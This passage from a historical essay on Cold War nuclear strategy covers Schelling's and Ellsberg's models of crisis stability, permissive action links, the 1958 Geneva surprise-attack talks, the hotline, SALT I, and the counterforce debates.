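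His main answer concerned warning systems. A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, officers who demand less evidence before acting will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it has reason to demand less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to demand less evidence too.

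The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by 1 percentage point, and each side answers any rise in the other's chance with a rise half as large. The second side's chance rises by half a point, the first's rises by another quarter, and the process dies out after the first side's chance has risen by about 1.33 points in total. If each side instead answers with a rise 1.2 times as large, each rise is larger than the last. Schelling's condition for a stable balance was that the product of the two response rates be less than 1.

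Even with a stable balance of this kind, both sides would be better off agreeing to respond less quickly. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because no inspector can see how long an officer will wait to be sure before responding. Schelling suggested that governments could instead visibly weaken their own ability to attack by surprise, or improve the warning systems on both sides. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

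The warning model shows that fear *can* compound between rational governments. It assumes that each side reacts to the other's current state of alert without expecting the other to react to its own. This is a strong assumption, because leaders in a crisis think constantly about how the other side will react. Schelling also had no figures for how strongly Washington or Moscow reacted to alarms, so he could not use the model to determine whether the balance in 1958 was stable.

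### Ellsberg's fuller set of payoffs

The *a*/*b* threshold leaves out several factors. Peace may have drawbacks for a government in trouble, as Wohlstetter had pointed out. An attack on an enemy whose bombers are already taking off will achieve less than a surprise attack. The calculation also takes the chance of attack as given and specifies no period, although a 10 percent risk this week is very different from the same risk spread over a decade. It also treats a government as one person who knows how bad each outcome would be.

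Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, addressed some of these omissions in a talk to fellow economists, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). He assigned each country three values: one for no all-out war, one for striking first and one for being struck first. He then added each country's estimate of the chance that the other would strike, for a total of eight quantities. He argued that any change in weapons or bases might alter all eight, but that many recommendations were based on its effect on only one.

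From the three values he derived a country's "critical risk", the chance of an enemy attack at which striking first and waiting look equally good. If *W* is the value of no war, *F* is the value of striking first and *S* is the value of being struck first, the critical risk is (*W* − *F*) / (*W* − *S*). When *W* is zero, this equals *a*/*b*. The table applies his formula to Soviet leaders, using invented values.

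| Situation | No war | Striking first | Being struck first | Soviet critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed American forces | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| The same, but a crisis is going badly for the Soviet Union | −15 | −20 | −100 | 0.06 |
| Well-protected American forces | 0 | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| Partly protected American forces | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus unprotected American missiles in Europe | 0 | −62 | −140 | 0.44 |

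The second row shows why a balance that seems safe in quiet times may fail in a crisis. The weapons are unchanged, but continued peace has become less attractive, so a 6 percent chance of being attacked is now enough to make striking first the better choice.

The last two rows use Ellsberg's example of placing unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. These might add a little to deterrence, since a few might survive a Soviet attack, but they would do far more damage if the United States fired them first. They therefore make being struck much worse for the Soviet Union, which lowers its critical risk. They also make striking first more attractive to the United States, so Soviet leaders may raise their estimate of the chance of an American attack just as the level they can tolerate falls. Wohlstetter had objected to the same missiles, and Ellsberg said that he was partly trying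 to formalize Wohlstetter's argument. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles had the opposite effect, because they made a Soviet first strike less rewarding without adding much to an American one.

Ellsberg thought that the mutual fear Schelling described mattered most when both countries' critical risks were low, meaning that each would strike first even if it saw only a small chance of being attacked. If each would strike only when nearly certain of being attacked, a few rounds of suspicion would do little harm.

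Ellsberg's scheme also had gaps. It gave striking first a single value, whether or not the enemy was attacking at the same time, while Schelling had counted a simultaneous attack separately. American officials had no good way to learn what Soviet leaders expected or how much they feared. Ellsberg called the scheme a machine for asking useful questions rather than providing answers. He added that officials tended to reject such frameworks as too simple and then rely on cruder ones they never spelled out.

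### Why survivable forces are not always enough

A force that can survive an attack can still make war more likely. By late 1957 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, was placing up to a third of his bombers on 15-minute alert, Wilson reports. This gave more of them a chance to escape, but a false alarm could now send them toward the Soviet Union. The fail-safe procedure would turn them back, but Soviet radar operators would not know that. When Power described the procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch their own. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other side had started a war.

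Schelling pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) that an accident leads to war only if somebody decides to attack because of it, and that the pressure to decide is greatest when minutes matter. A commander whose weapons need warning to survive an attack must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the ability to retaliate. If his weapons are in silos or at sea, he can wait, and the enemy has less reason to expect him to panic. Schelling allowed that keeping bombers always in the air might cause more accidents, but thought it could still make accidental war less likely, because fewer bombers would be at risk on the ground.

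The same conflict arose later over launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The physicist Richard Garwin, a government science adviser, thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, a former RAND analyst, attacked it in the *Washington Post*, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Reagan administration decided to keep Soviet planners unsure about launch on warning without relying on it irrevocably. Garwin had a point, because an attacker cannot count on destroying missiles that may already have left. But the threat works only if leaders are prepared to start a nuclear war based on sensor warnings, and Schelling had wanted to free them from that choice.

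Protecting only one side's weapons can also leave a crisis unstable, because the exposed side still cannot afford to wait.

Arms race stability is a different condition, in which neither side has much reason to build more weapons in response to the other's. Two countries with 50 exposed bombers each may have little reason to build more, yet be very unstable in a crisis. If each builds 300 missiles in silos, neither can disarm the other, but each may wonder whether the other will stop building. Schelling acknowledged that fewer weapons might mean fewer accidents, but argued that a force too small to be secure would make both sides nervous. He later applied the same reasoning to limits on missile numbers.

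Even a successful alert could be hard to end. If both countries go on full alert, the first to stand down is briefly exposed to the other. Schelling wanted governments to work out beforehand how they would stand down together, and to have observers ready to confirm it.

### An idea from macroeconomics

Wilson, a historian of science, traces the idea of stability to Schelling's early career, though strategists have often treated it as part of the logic of deterrence or as another name for secure second-strike forces. In the 1940s Schelling built mathematical models of the national economy based on John Maynard Keynes's ideas. In these models, total income and total spending adjusted to each other until they reached a balance, and the balance was stable if they returned to it after a disturbance. Schelling tested for this by drawing a line for income and a line for spending and seeing which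 way they crossed. His 1958 paper described the same test in words and used the same vocabulary of "multipliers" and "explosive" systems. Schelling never acknowledged the connection, either in print or in his exchanges with Wilson before his death in 2016.

Wilson finds that Schelling knew little or nothing about RAND's work on secure second-strike forces when he wrote the paper. The two ideas came together over the following months. Wohlstetter began to talk about stability in May 1958, soon after the paper circulated at RAND. That September he called the balance "unstable" in a draft of "The Delicate Balance of Terror", then crossed the word out and wrote that devising "a stable equilibrium" took ingenuity and realism. Schelling arrived at RAND late that summer, learned about first and second strikes, and by December was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side could destroy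 the other's ability to strike back. Kaufmann, Brodie and Henry Kissinger, then an academic strategist, soon adopted the term.

Wilson concludes that Wohlstetter and others used stability to justify policies they had already chosen. The dates support this, since RAND had recommended dispersal and shelters years earlier. But Wilson separates protecting the bombers from stability too sharply. RAND's 1956 report on the bomber force had already linked protection with "stability", and in 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman had warned of governments becoming trigger happy. Schelling added the idea of a balance that could correct itself after a shock, and a condition for when it would.

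Whatever its origin, the *a*/*b* calculation requires only a comparison of two losses, and it gives a good reason to protect weapons. The claim of self-correction is harder to defend. Keynesian economists believed the economy was stable because it kept running at about the same level, and they discarded models that implied otherwise. Schelling had no such record for nuclear deterrence, which had existed between two armed sides for less than ten years. When strategists called a weapon stabilizing, they were predicting how people would behave when frightened, and the technical word made the prediction sound more certain than it was.

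Schelling's own advice shows the danger. He had explained how fear might cause a war, but his advice during the 1961 Berlin crisis relied on fear. In a paper for the White House, he argued that if President Kennedy used nuclear weapons, he should use a few selectively to impress on Soviet leaders the risk of a general war. Wilson infers that Schelling was confident in this approach because he believed a stable system could absorb a shock.

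### Locks on nuclear weapons

Schelling's calculations all began with some chance that a country would attack without meaning to. Iklé, a sociologist at RAND in the 1950s, studied how this might start if a nuclear weapon went off by accident or someone with access to it chose to set it off. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop.

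Iklé later recalled, in a passage reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. He remembered American weapons as having no safety locks until 1957. Coded locks came after 1957, and several other groups contributed to them.

Some safety measures were in place before Iklé finished his study. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) writes that the Air Force's weapon safety study group began in 1957 and that environmental sensors were introduced in warheads in 1958. Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, which designed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. By June 1960 the Air Force group had completed about 70 studies and reviews, and the Defense Department extended the practice to the other services. Its directive called for measures to prevent anyone from deliberately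 arming or launching a weapon without authority. This was Iklé's concern, but the department based most of the directive on the Air Force group's existing practice.

The pressure for coded locks came from the deployment of American weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited bases there in December 1960 and were highly critical of the arrangements for keeping the weapons under American control. After reading the committee's report, Kennedy temporarily stopped sending more weapons to the allies, and Sandia began urgent work on a coded lock. Bellovin (2004) says the locks also guard against terrorists and rogue American troops, but identifies control over allies as the original motive.

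The military was unenthusiastic about "prescribed action links". The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Officials renamed the devices "permissive action links", hoping this would sound less restrictive.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible uses for the locks in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). They could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, and make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly addressed the danger from individuals. Fully preventing the use of a stolen weapon would require further work on devices that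 would destroy it if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock, opened by a numerical code, for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. Bombs that were hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in self-destructing safes.

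Wiesner gave Kennedy five options, the narrowest of which covered only weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain. On June 6 Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every weapon sent to NATO commands, including those assigned to American units. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy could have chosen a cheaper option if he had worried only about the allies, but including American units also addressed the danger that Iklé had studied.

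Iklé proposed locks more than three years before Kennedy ordered them, and he treated the risk of a rogue or deranged airman as a problem for weapon designers to solve. But the released text of Wiesner's memorandum mentions neither Iklé nor RAND. The congressional committee made the matter urgent, and engineers at Sandia and the Livermore weapons laboratory developed the devices. Wiesner, McNamara and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pushed for them inside the administration. Iklé's study probably helped make the danger a respectable subject, but the evidence does not show that it caused Kennedy's decision.

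Under the definitions used here, the locks were a stability idea, since they left the number and power of the weapons unchanged. They took some freedom from commanders, and a retaliatory strike might fail if the code did not arrive. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that in an emergency the code could go to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old readiness. This made the locks easier to accept, but a government might give up their protection in a crisis, when it needed that protection most. Kennedy's order also left out the long-range missiles in the United States. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman until they had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

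## Arms control as something other than disarmament

The United States could dig silos and fit locks to its weapons on its own, but it needed Soviet cooperation to limit the missiles aimed at those silos or to convince a frightened Soviet commander that a false alarm was false. *Strategy and Arms Control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961), which grew out of a summer study, dealt with such problems. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, defined arms control as every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the political and economic costs of preparing for it. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) quotes this definition and notes that the term now has a narrower meaning in common use.

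This definition does not require either side to have fewer weapons. A rule that kept each side's bombers away from the other's borders would count as arms control, and so would a treaty that let both sides replace exposed missiles with a larger number of protected ones.

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons as an end in itself. Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, reprinted two official proposals for it in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One, a set of principles put before the United Nations in 1952, called for cutting forces until no state could start a war. In the other, from September 1959, the Soviet Union proposed that all states disband their armed forces within four years and keep only police with small arms.

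### Cooperation as part of military policy

Schelling set out the alternative in the same issue of the journal, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005, first published in 1960). He argued that a measure could help the Russians without hurting the Americans. Both countries wanted to avoid a war begun out of fear, by mistake or through the actions of a third country, and both wasted money on programs that canceled each other out. The United States might be safer if it gave up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack and got the Soviet Union to do the same.

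Cooperation of this kind did not depend on trust. Schelling pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk wine from the same glass. He thought pretending to trust the Russians might even hinder cooperation, because each side had to admit its distrust before it could see what they had in common.

The objection that officers raised most readily was that the Russians could not be trusted. In 1957, when American negotiators seemed to be making progress in disarmament talks in London, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters, "We cannot trust the Russians on a disarmament agreement or anything." The journalist Saville Davis recounts in *Daedalus* that Radford and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission fought hard against any agreement. It was harder to raise this objection against a proposal that already assumed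 the Russians would cheat if they could.

Officers also had less to lose from arms control than from disarmament. Arms control was meant to protect the ability to retaliate, so an Air Force general could see it as another way to help his bombers survive a surprise attack. Schelling warned that it might cost more money than it saved, but higher spending would not have troubled the general. Schelling hoped that the military services would eventually support it.

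Advocates of limited agreements usually defended them as steps toward a world without weapons, which gave anyone who doubted that goal a reason to oppose the first step. Schelling wanted each measure judged by its own effects, so that officials could take up one at a time. In his 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control*, he presented arms control as an extension of traditional strategy. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, finds that this argument appealed to more people at home and abroad than either unlimited competition or complete disarmament did, because it presented modest measures as the result of rational, technical analysis.

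Schelling suggested choosing measures by asking which technical developments both sides would rather not have had. If neither wanted anyone to be confident that a missile could destroy a silo, they could ban tests of large weapons while either side had a missile in a hardened silo that it could use as a test target. If both wished that radar had a longer range, each could let the other build a station on its territory.

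He admitted that the answers would go out of date. A satellite that gave warning of an attack one year might help an attacker pick targets the next. A single narrow measure might also favor one side too much to be acceptable, while a package that balanced the advantages would be harder to analyze.

He therefore doubted that signed treaties would always be the main form of arms control. Each country already kept its bomber patrols behind lines that the other could recognize, and neither jammed the other's military communications. Nobody had negotiated these limits. Each side observed them because it expected the other to abandon them if it did. Unspoken limits had to be simple, since two governments that could not discuss the details were much more likely to settle on "no nuclear weapons" than on "no nuclear weapons above a certain size".

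Schelling's best example was the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 without a treaty. According to McDonnell, it lasted almost three years, while negotiators argued over how to detect secret tests, and collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Schelling had said that such an arrangement might be temporary, but that a signed one might be too. Still, the pause shows that a government that never formally accepted a limit can abandon it with little notice.

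### Why a low ceiling on missiles can be dangerous

The difference from disarmament was clearest in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling considered a treaty that allowed each side the same number of missiles. He assumed that deterring a first strike required an average of 100 missiles to survive it, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target.

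Each round of shots, one at every missile the victim started with, halves the victim's force. To reduce that force to 100 missiles, an attacker must fire one round if the victim has 200 missiles, two if it has 400, and three if it has 800. These attacks take 200, 800 and 2,400 shots respectively. The last column of the table subtracts the missiles that the treaty allows the attacker.

| Missiles allowed to each side | Shots needed to leave the victim with 100 | Extra missiles the attacker must build in secret |
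|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The attacker needs slightly more than these numbers to push the victim below 100, so a few hidden missiles would be enough under the lowest ceiling. Under the highest, the attacker would have to build and conceal twice as many missiles as the treaty allowed it. Neither side could hope to get that far ahead, so neither would need to panic if it fell a little behind.

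Schelling's attacker cannot see which missiles it has already destroyed, so it wastes many shots on them. If it could, it would need about two shots for each missile destroyed, or 600 under the middle ceiling and 1,400 under the highest. A high ceiling would still be safer, but the attacker would never need more than twice as many missiles as the victim had.

The result depends even more on accuracy. If each missile had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, an attacker could fire its permitted 800 missiles, one at each of the victim's 800, and leave only 80. A high limit on missiles protects both sides only as long as one missile is unlikely to destroy another.

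Schelling called the example greatly simplified and said it was not a strong argument for an arms race, only a reason to examine each proposed limit separately. By the same reasoning, he thought negotiators should first limit exposed weapons that would be lost if their owner waited to use them, and weapons useful mainly for destroying the other side's missiles before launch. He thought they should leave alone, or even welcome, missile submarines that the other side could not find.

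### The disarmers' reply

Wiesner accepted this kind of arithmetic but thought it could lead to much smaller forces. In his *Daedalus* example, each side had 200 missiles in shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. If half the attacker's shots landed within a mile of their targets, the attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 percent chance of cutting the victim's force to 10. Even a modest inspection system would detect the 800 illegal missiles this would require. Better inspection would let each side keep fewer missiles, so governments could begin with 200 to 500 and reduce that number as they gained confidence, possibly to none.

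The two calculations largely agree. If each shot has an even chance of destroying a missile, as Schelling assumed, reducing 200 missiles to 10 would take nearly 900 shots. A ceiling of 200 therefore looks fairly safe if only 10 missiles must survive, but dangerous if 100 must. Wiesner said the number needed depended on one's view of Soviet leaders. Some specialists believed those leaders would sacrifice a third of their people to dominate the world, in which case one or two hundred American missiles had to survive. Wiesner thought they would be unlikely to risk their major cities if they believed any missiles would survive, but nobody had a way to test either opinion.

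Schelling's table measures only the temptation to strike first, so it leaves out other advantages of small forces. Wiesner mentioned the danger of accidental war and the likelihood that countries without nuclear weapons would object to large arsenals. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control also included reducing the violence of a war and the cost of preparing for it. A ceiling of 800 might make war less likely than a ceiling of 200, but it would cost more, and a war could be far worse.

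Schelling compared mutual deterrence to an exchange of hostages, with each country's population in the other's hands. He therefore called a weapon that could kill people but not damage the enemy's missiles "profoundly defensive", since its owner gained nothing by using it first. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, whose essay also appeared in *Daedalus*, objected to the whole approach. He thought it immoral to hold civilians hostage for what their governments did. Even if deterrence worked, he argued, people who lived for years under such a threat would become callous and lose the values the weapons were supposed to protect.

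Fromm defended complete unilateral disarmament as less risky than a continued arms race, though he knew that neither government would accept it. In the meantime, he wanted the United States to take limited steps, such as stopping nuclear tests or giving up a military base, without waiting for a Soviet promise. He expected the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Fromm saw these steps as a path to abolishing weapons, while Schelling recommended similar unspoken bargaining as a way to live with them.

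Schelling answered the general case for disarmament by arguing that a disarmed world could rearm, and that a small lead would then matter more than it does when both sides have many weapons. He also thought some disarmers used a double standard, considering governments too foolish to keep weapons without using them yet wise enough to abolish them all and never start again. These are strong objections to complete disarmament, but they do little to weaken the case for Wiesner's plan, which kept a small protected force until inspection had been shown to work.

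### The surprise-attack conference of 1958

By the time these essays appeared, the two governments had already tried to discuss surprise attack and failed. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it within weeks. In 1958 the two sides agreed to send experts to Geneva. In August the American Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) delivered a study to help prepare for what it called "discussions (not negotiations)".

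The conference opened on November 10, according to the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959). Wohlstetter, who had shown the Air Force how exposed its bombers were, went as an adviser to the American delegation in these talks with the country that might attack them. The conference broke up in December without an agreement.

The Western experts concentrated on how to observe missiles, aircraft and other means of attack. The Soviet experts also wanted to discuss troops and nuclear weapons in central Europe, which the Western experts considered political matters outside their instructions. According to a State Department record, William Foster, who led the Americans, suspected that the Soviet experts were trying to avoid inspection of their missiles. He thought they might only want to keep the Americans talking while Soviet strength grew, though he did not rule out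 agreement on some measures.

Wiesner, who was also in the delegation, partly blamed his own side. He wrote in *Daedalus* that the Americans had arrived with very little technical preparation, no definite national position and no guidance on what to achieve. The Soviet experts often seemed even less prepared.

Better preparation might not have been enough, because inspection threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States. Soviet leaders faced American bombers based around their borders, and they protected their own forces partly by keeping their locations secret. Schelling recognized that an inspector who can watch a missile constantly also knows where to aim at it and can tell when it is out of order. He recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilized a large part of the American B-36 bomber force, and thought it just as well that no Soviet inspector had been there to see it.

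An honest inspection in 1958 would have shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. Soviet leaders would have lost the benefit of American fears about their strength and gained little in return, since inspection alone did nothing to protect their weapons. Schelling concluded that a scheme offering only inspection had poor prospects. Such a scheme would have to send authentic warnings within hours, and eventually minutes, without causing false alarms of its own. He thought inspection would work better alongside limits on where each side could put its forces.

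Not everyone in Washington thought the danger was pressing. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, recorded the president's view in *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower accepted that missiles could destroy much of a nation's strength, but he thought retaliation would make such an attack senseless as a way of waging war. He expected the Soviet Union to need at least a few years to acquire enough missiles to stop fearing that retaliation.

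### The hotline

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, which became known as the hotline. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October.

People often credit Schelling with the idea. In his 1960 essay, he urged the two governments to settle in advance who would contact whom in an emergency and what evidence each could give to calm the other. He also wanted inspectors within a few hours' travel of the places where they might be needed. He suggested stationing some Russians at strategic points around the United States, where they could see that no attack was under way and report home through channels that Moscow trusted.

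The hotline gave the leaders a way to talk but no way to check what they were told. Schelling thought words might be enough in a few cases. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident on a Soviet base, Moscow could quickly tell Washington that it knew the cause and did not blame the Americans. But a president who said that American bombers over the Arctic were not on their way to attack would have to prove it, because an attacker would say the same thing. The governments adopted the easiest part of Schelling's proposal, the direct link, and left out the inspectors whose reports would have made a message believable.

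His influence on the decision is hard to measure. He had made a careful case for emergency communication before the Cuban missile crisis, but others were also calling for a direct line, and the delays of October 1962 gave both governments an obvious reason to want one. The hotline was meant to improve stability and took nothing away from either country's armed forces, so few people had reason to oppose it.

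### The agreements of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks did produce limits on weapons. President Richard Nixon signed the resulting agreements, usually called SALT I, in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union defenses against long-range missiles at only two sites each. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles.

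The case for limiting missile defenses follows from the need for a second-strike capability. Suppose a first strike leaves the victim with 100 of its 1,000 missiles, and the attacker's defenses can shoot down 90. Those defenses would hardly matter against all 1,000 missiles, but they would stop all but 10 of the survivors. Such a defense is most useful to a country that strikes first, and a rival may take it as a sign that its owner plans to. Wiesner wrote in *Daedalus* in 1960 that an agreement based on protected missiles should explicitly prohibit effective missile defenses if they looked possible.

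*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) lists the limits on offensive weapons. The United States could keep about 1,050 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. On submarines, the United States could have 656 missile launchers and the Soviet Union 740, rising to 710 and 950 if they dismantled older launchers.

The agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate in flight and go to different targets. The Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 of them when the agreement expired in 1977. It also went ahead with work on three new weapons: the MX land-based missile, the Trident submarine missile, and the B-1 bomber.

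Schelling's missile example is reassuring only if each missile carries one warhead. Under a ceiling of 800 missiles, an attacker whose shots each had an even chance of destroying a missile would need 2,400 shots to cut the victim's force to 100, so it would have to build 1,600 more missiles in secret. If each missile carries three warheads, the 800 permitted missiles supply all 2,400 shots, and the attacker can threaten the other side's force without breaking the treaty. Multiple warheads also make land-based missiles more tempting targets, because one attacking warhead may destroy three.

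Both agreements count as restraint, since each side gave up weapons it could have built. It is less clear how much the United States gave up. Nixon had wanted a missile defense partly as something to bargain with, but the Senate approved money for it in August 1969 by one vote. Congress was also reluctant to pay for new offensive weapons, while the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly. Nixon accepted a limit on a defense he might have lost anyway, and got the Soviet Union to stop adding launchers.

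Cameron reports that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, insisted that the new weapons were essential to the credibility of American promises to allies, and that the administration pressed ahead with them partly to win his department's approval of the 1972 agreements. Schelling had expected officers to support agreements that left them with a secure force, but the ones the Defense Department supported in 1972 also left it free to improve its weapons.

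### What the leaders wanted

Nixon defended the agreements to Congress in terms close to Schelling's. He said they reduced fear by reducing its causes and slowed a wasteful and dangerous arms race. In private, he doubted that he had made a good bargain. Historians disagree about how much the search for stability explains what he and earlier presidents did.

Cameron argues that stability cannot explain the agreements of the 1960s and 1970s. In his view, American and Soviet leaders used arms control to contain changes in world politics that might weaken them both or draw them into war. One such change would have been a nuclear-armed West Germany, which Soviet leaders greatly feared. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them. It came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would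 not acquire nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

Another worry was the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon acquire them, including China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. McDonnell shows how the two governments agreed on an arrangement between 1964 and 1966 that kept existing nuclear cooperation within NATO but denied West Germany a force of its own. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. McDonnell finds that rival powers cooperate more easily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, and keeping third countries from getting the bomb met that condition better than counting each other's missiles.

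By the time of SALT, the Vietnam War had also turned many Americans against military spending, and Nixon's efforts to end the war were going badly. Cameron says the White House sped up the talks in late 1970 because it needed to show that its foreign policy was producing results.

Gallagher gives the theory more credit, writing that Schelling and Halperin's reasoning provided the intellectual basis for agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, restrained the arms race and helped governments manage crises. But she faults arms controllers for treating questions about an enemy's intentions as technical. This left them poorly equipped for the reaction after 1972, when critics such as the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that favored stronger US forces, claimed that the Soviet Union was using the agreements to lull the West while gaining superiority.

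Cameron better explains why presidents wanted agreements. A government concerned above all with removing the temptation to strike first would have made limiting multiple warheads a priority, but the Nixon administration was counting on them to keep its lead. The difficulty of verification is a partial excuse, because satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The analysts' theory does more to explain the terms of the agreements. A president who needed a treaty for other reasons still had to decide what to put in it, and the analysts had been explaining for more than a decade why both sides might be safer without large missile defenses.

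By 1985 Schelling thought that arms control had "gone off the tracks". In an article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Cameron quotes, he approved of the 1972 agreements but criticized later negotiators for arguing over numbers of weapons and neglecting the features that could make a first strike attractive, such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available for each target. But the problem started earlier than he acknowledged, because the 1972 agreements had already limited launchers without limiting warheads.

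Cameron sees the new technology as part of the bargain. Once the Soviet Union had as many missiles as the United States, allies in Europe could reasonably doubt that an American president would risk New York to defend Bonn. Better American weapons were meant to reassure them, so that they would not build their own nuclear forces and wreck the nonproliferation agreements. It is uncertain how useful the improvements were militarily, and some officials valued them mainly for how they looked to allies. On this account, American leaders knowingly accepted some of the instability that Schelling warned about because they were more afraid of losing their allies' confidence.

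## Counterforce and damage limitation

Even before the 1972 agreements, people doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Bonn. In the late 1950s some RAND strategists used this doubt to argue that the United States should aim its nuclear weapons mainly at Soviet forces. If the Soviet army invaded West Germany and the only American nuclear plan was to destroy Soviet cities, a president who carried it out would lose American cities in return, so Soviet leaders might conclude that he would do nothing. If he could instead destroy most of the bombers and missiles that threatened American cities, he would have less to fear from using nuclear weapons, and his promise to defend the allies would be easier to believe.

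Their other argument was that, once a war had started, a government that had lost its cities would have little reason to spare the enemy's. Kaufmann therefore proposed that American forces attack Soviet military targets, leave Soviet cities alone, and keep a protected reserve that could destroy those cities later. Soviet leaders would know that they could still save their cities by sparing American ones. This became known as the "no-cities" doctrine. Malcolm Hoag, a RAND economist, called it "restrained counterforce" in 1963 remarks summarized by Weiler (1963). Minimum deterrence is meant only to prevent a war, while ordinary counterforce is also meant to limit the damage if one comes. Hoag's restrained version was meant to do both and to keep deterring the enemy during the war.

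### Insurance that could provoke an attack

Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, argued at length for damage limitation. Supporters of minimum deterrence, many of them in the Army and Navy, thought that the prospect of about ten million Russian dead would be enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen replied that this was too little to deter a Soviet government that feared an even worse American attack. They also pointed out that even strong deterrence might fail through accident or miscalculation, so the United States needed a way to limit the damage if it did.

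Wohlstetter and Rowen estimated how many lives counterforce and defenses might save if the Soviet Union began a war by miscalculation in 1963, with a poorly coordinated attack. With no counterforce and no effective defenses, as many as 160 million Americans might die. Better protection for American bombers and missiles, a modest counterforce capability and sheltered air defenses might together cut the deaths to about 60 million. Fallout shelters could reduce them further, to about 30 million. Wohlstetter and Rowen answered readers who might see no real difference between 60 million and 160 million deaths by pointing out that the difference was 100 million people.

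Critics objected that American missiles would hit empty launchers, because the Soviet weapons would already be on their way. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought a sensible Soviet planner would hold many weapons back, since sending everything at once would give warning and leave nothing to bargain with. This was plausible, but their encouraging figures came from a hypothetical war that the attacker had planned badly. They conceded that nothing could reliably prevent a careful enemy from doing catastrophic damage.

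They also set out the main objection to their own proposal. If the United States could disarm the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders would have a reason to attack first, and American city defenses would strengthen that reason. They wrote that any attempt to contain the catastrophe also "in some degree, invites it".

They answered that the insurance would be limited, because a careful Soviet Union could still kill 40 or 50 million Americans even if the United States struck first. No president would start such a war lightly, so they judged the added instability "no more than tolerable".

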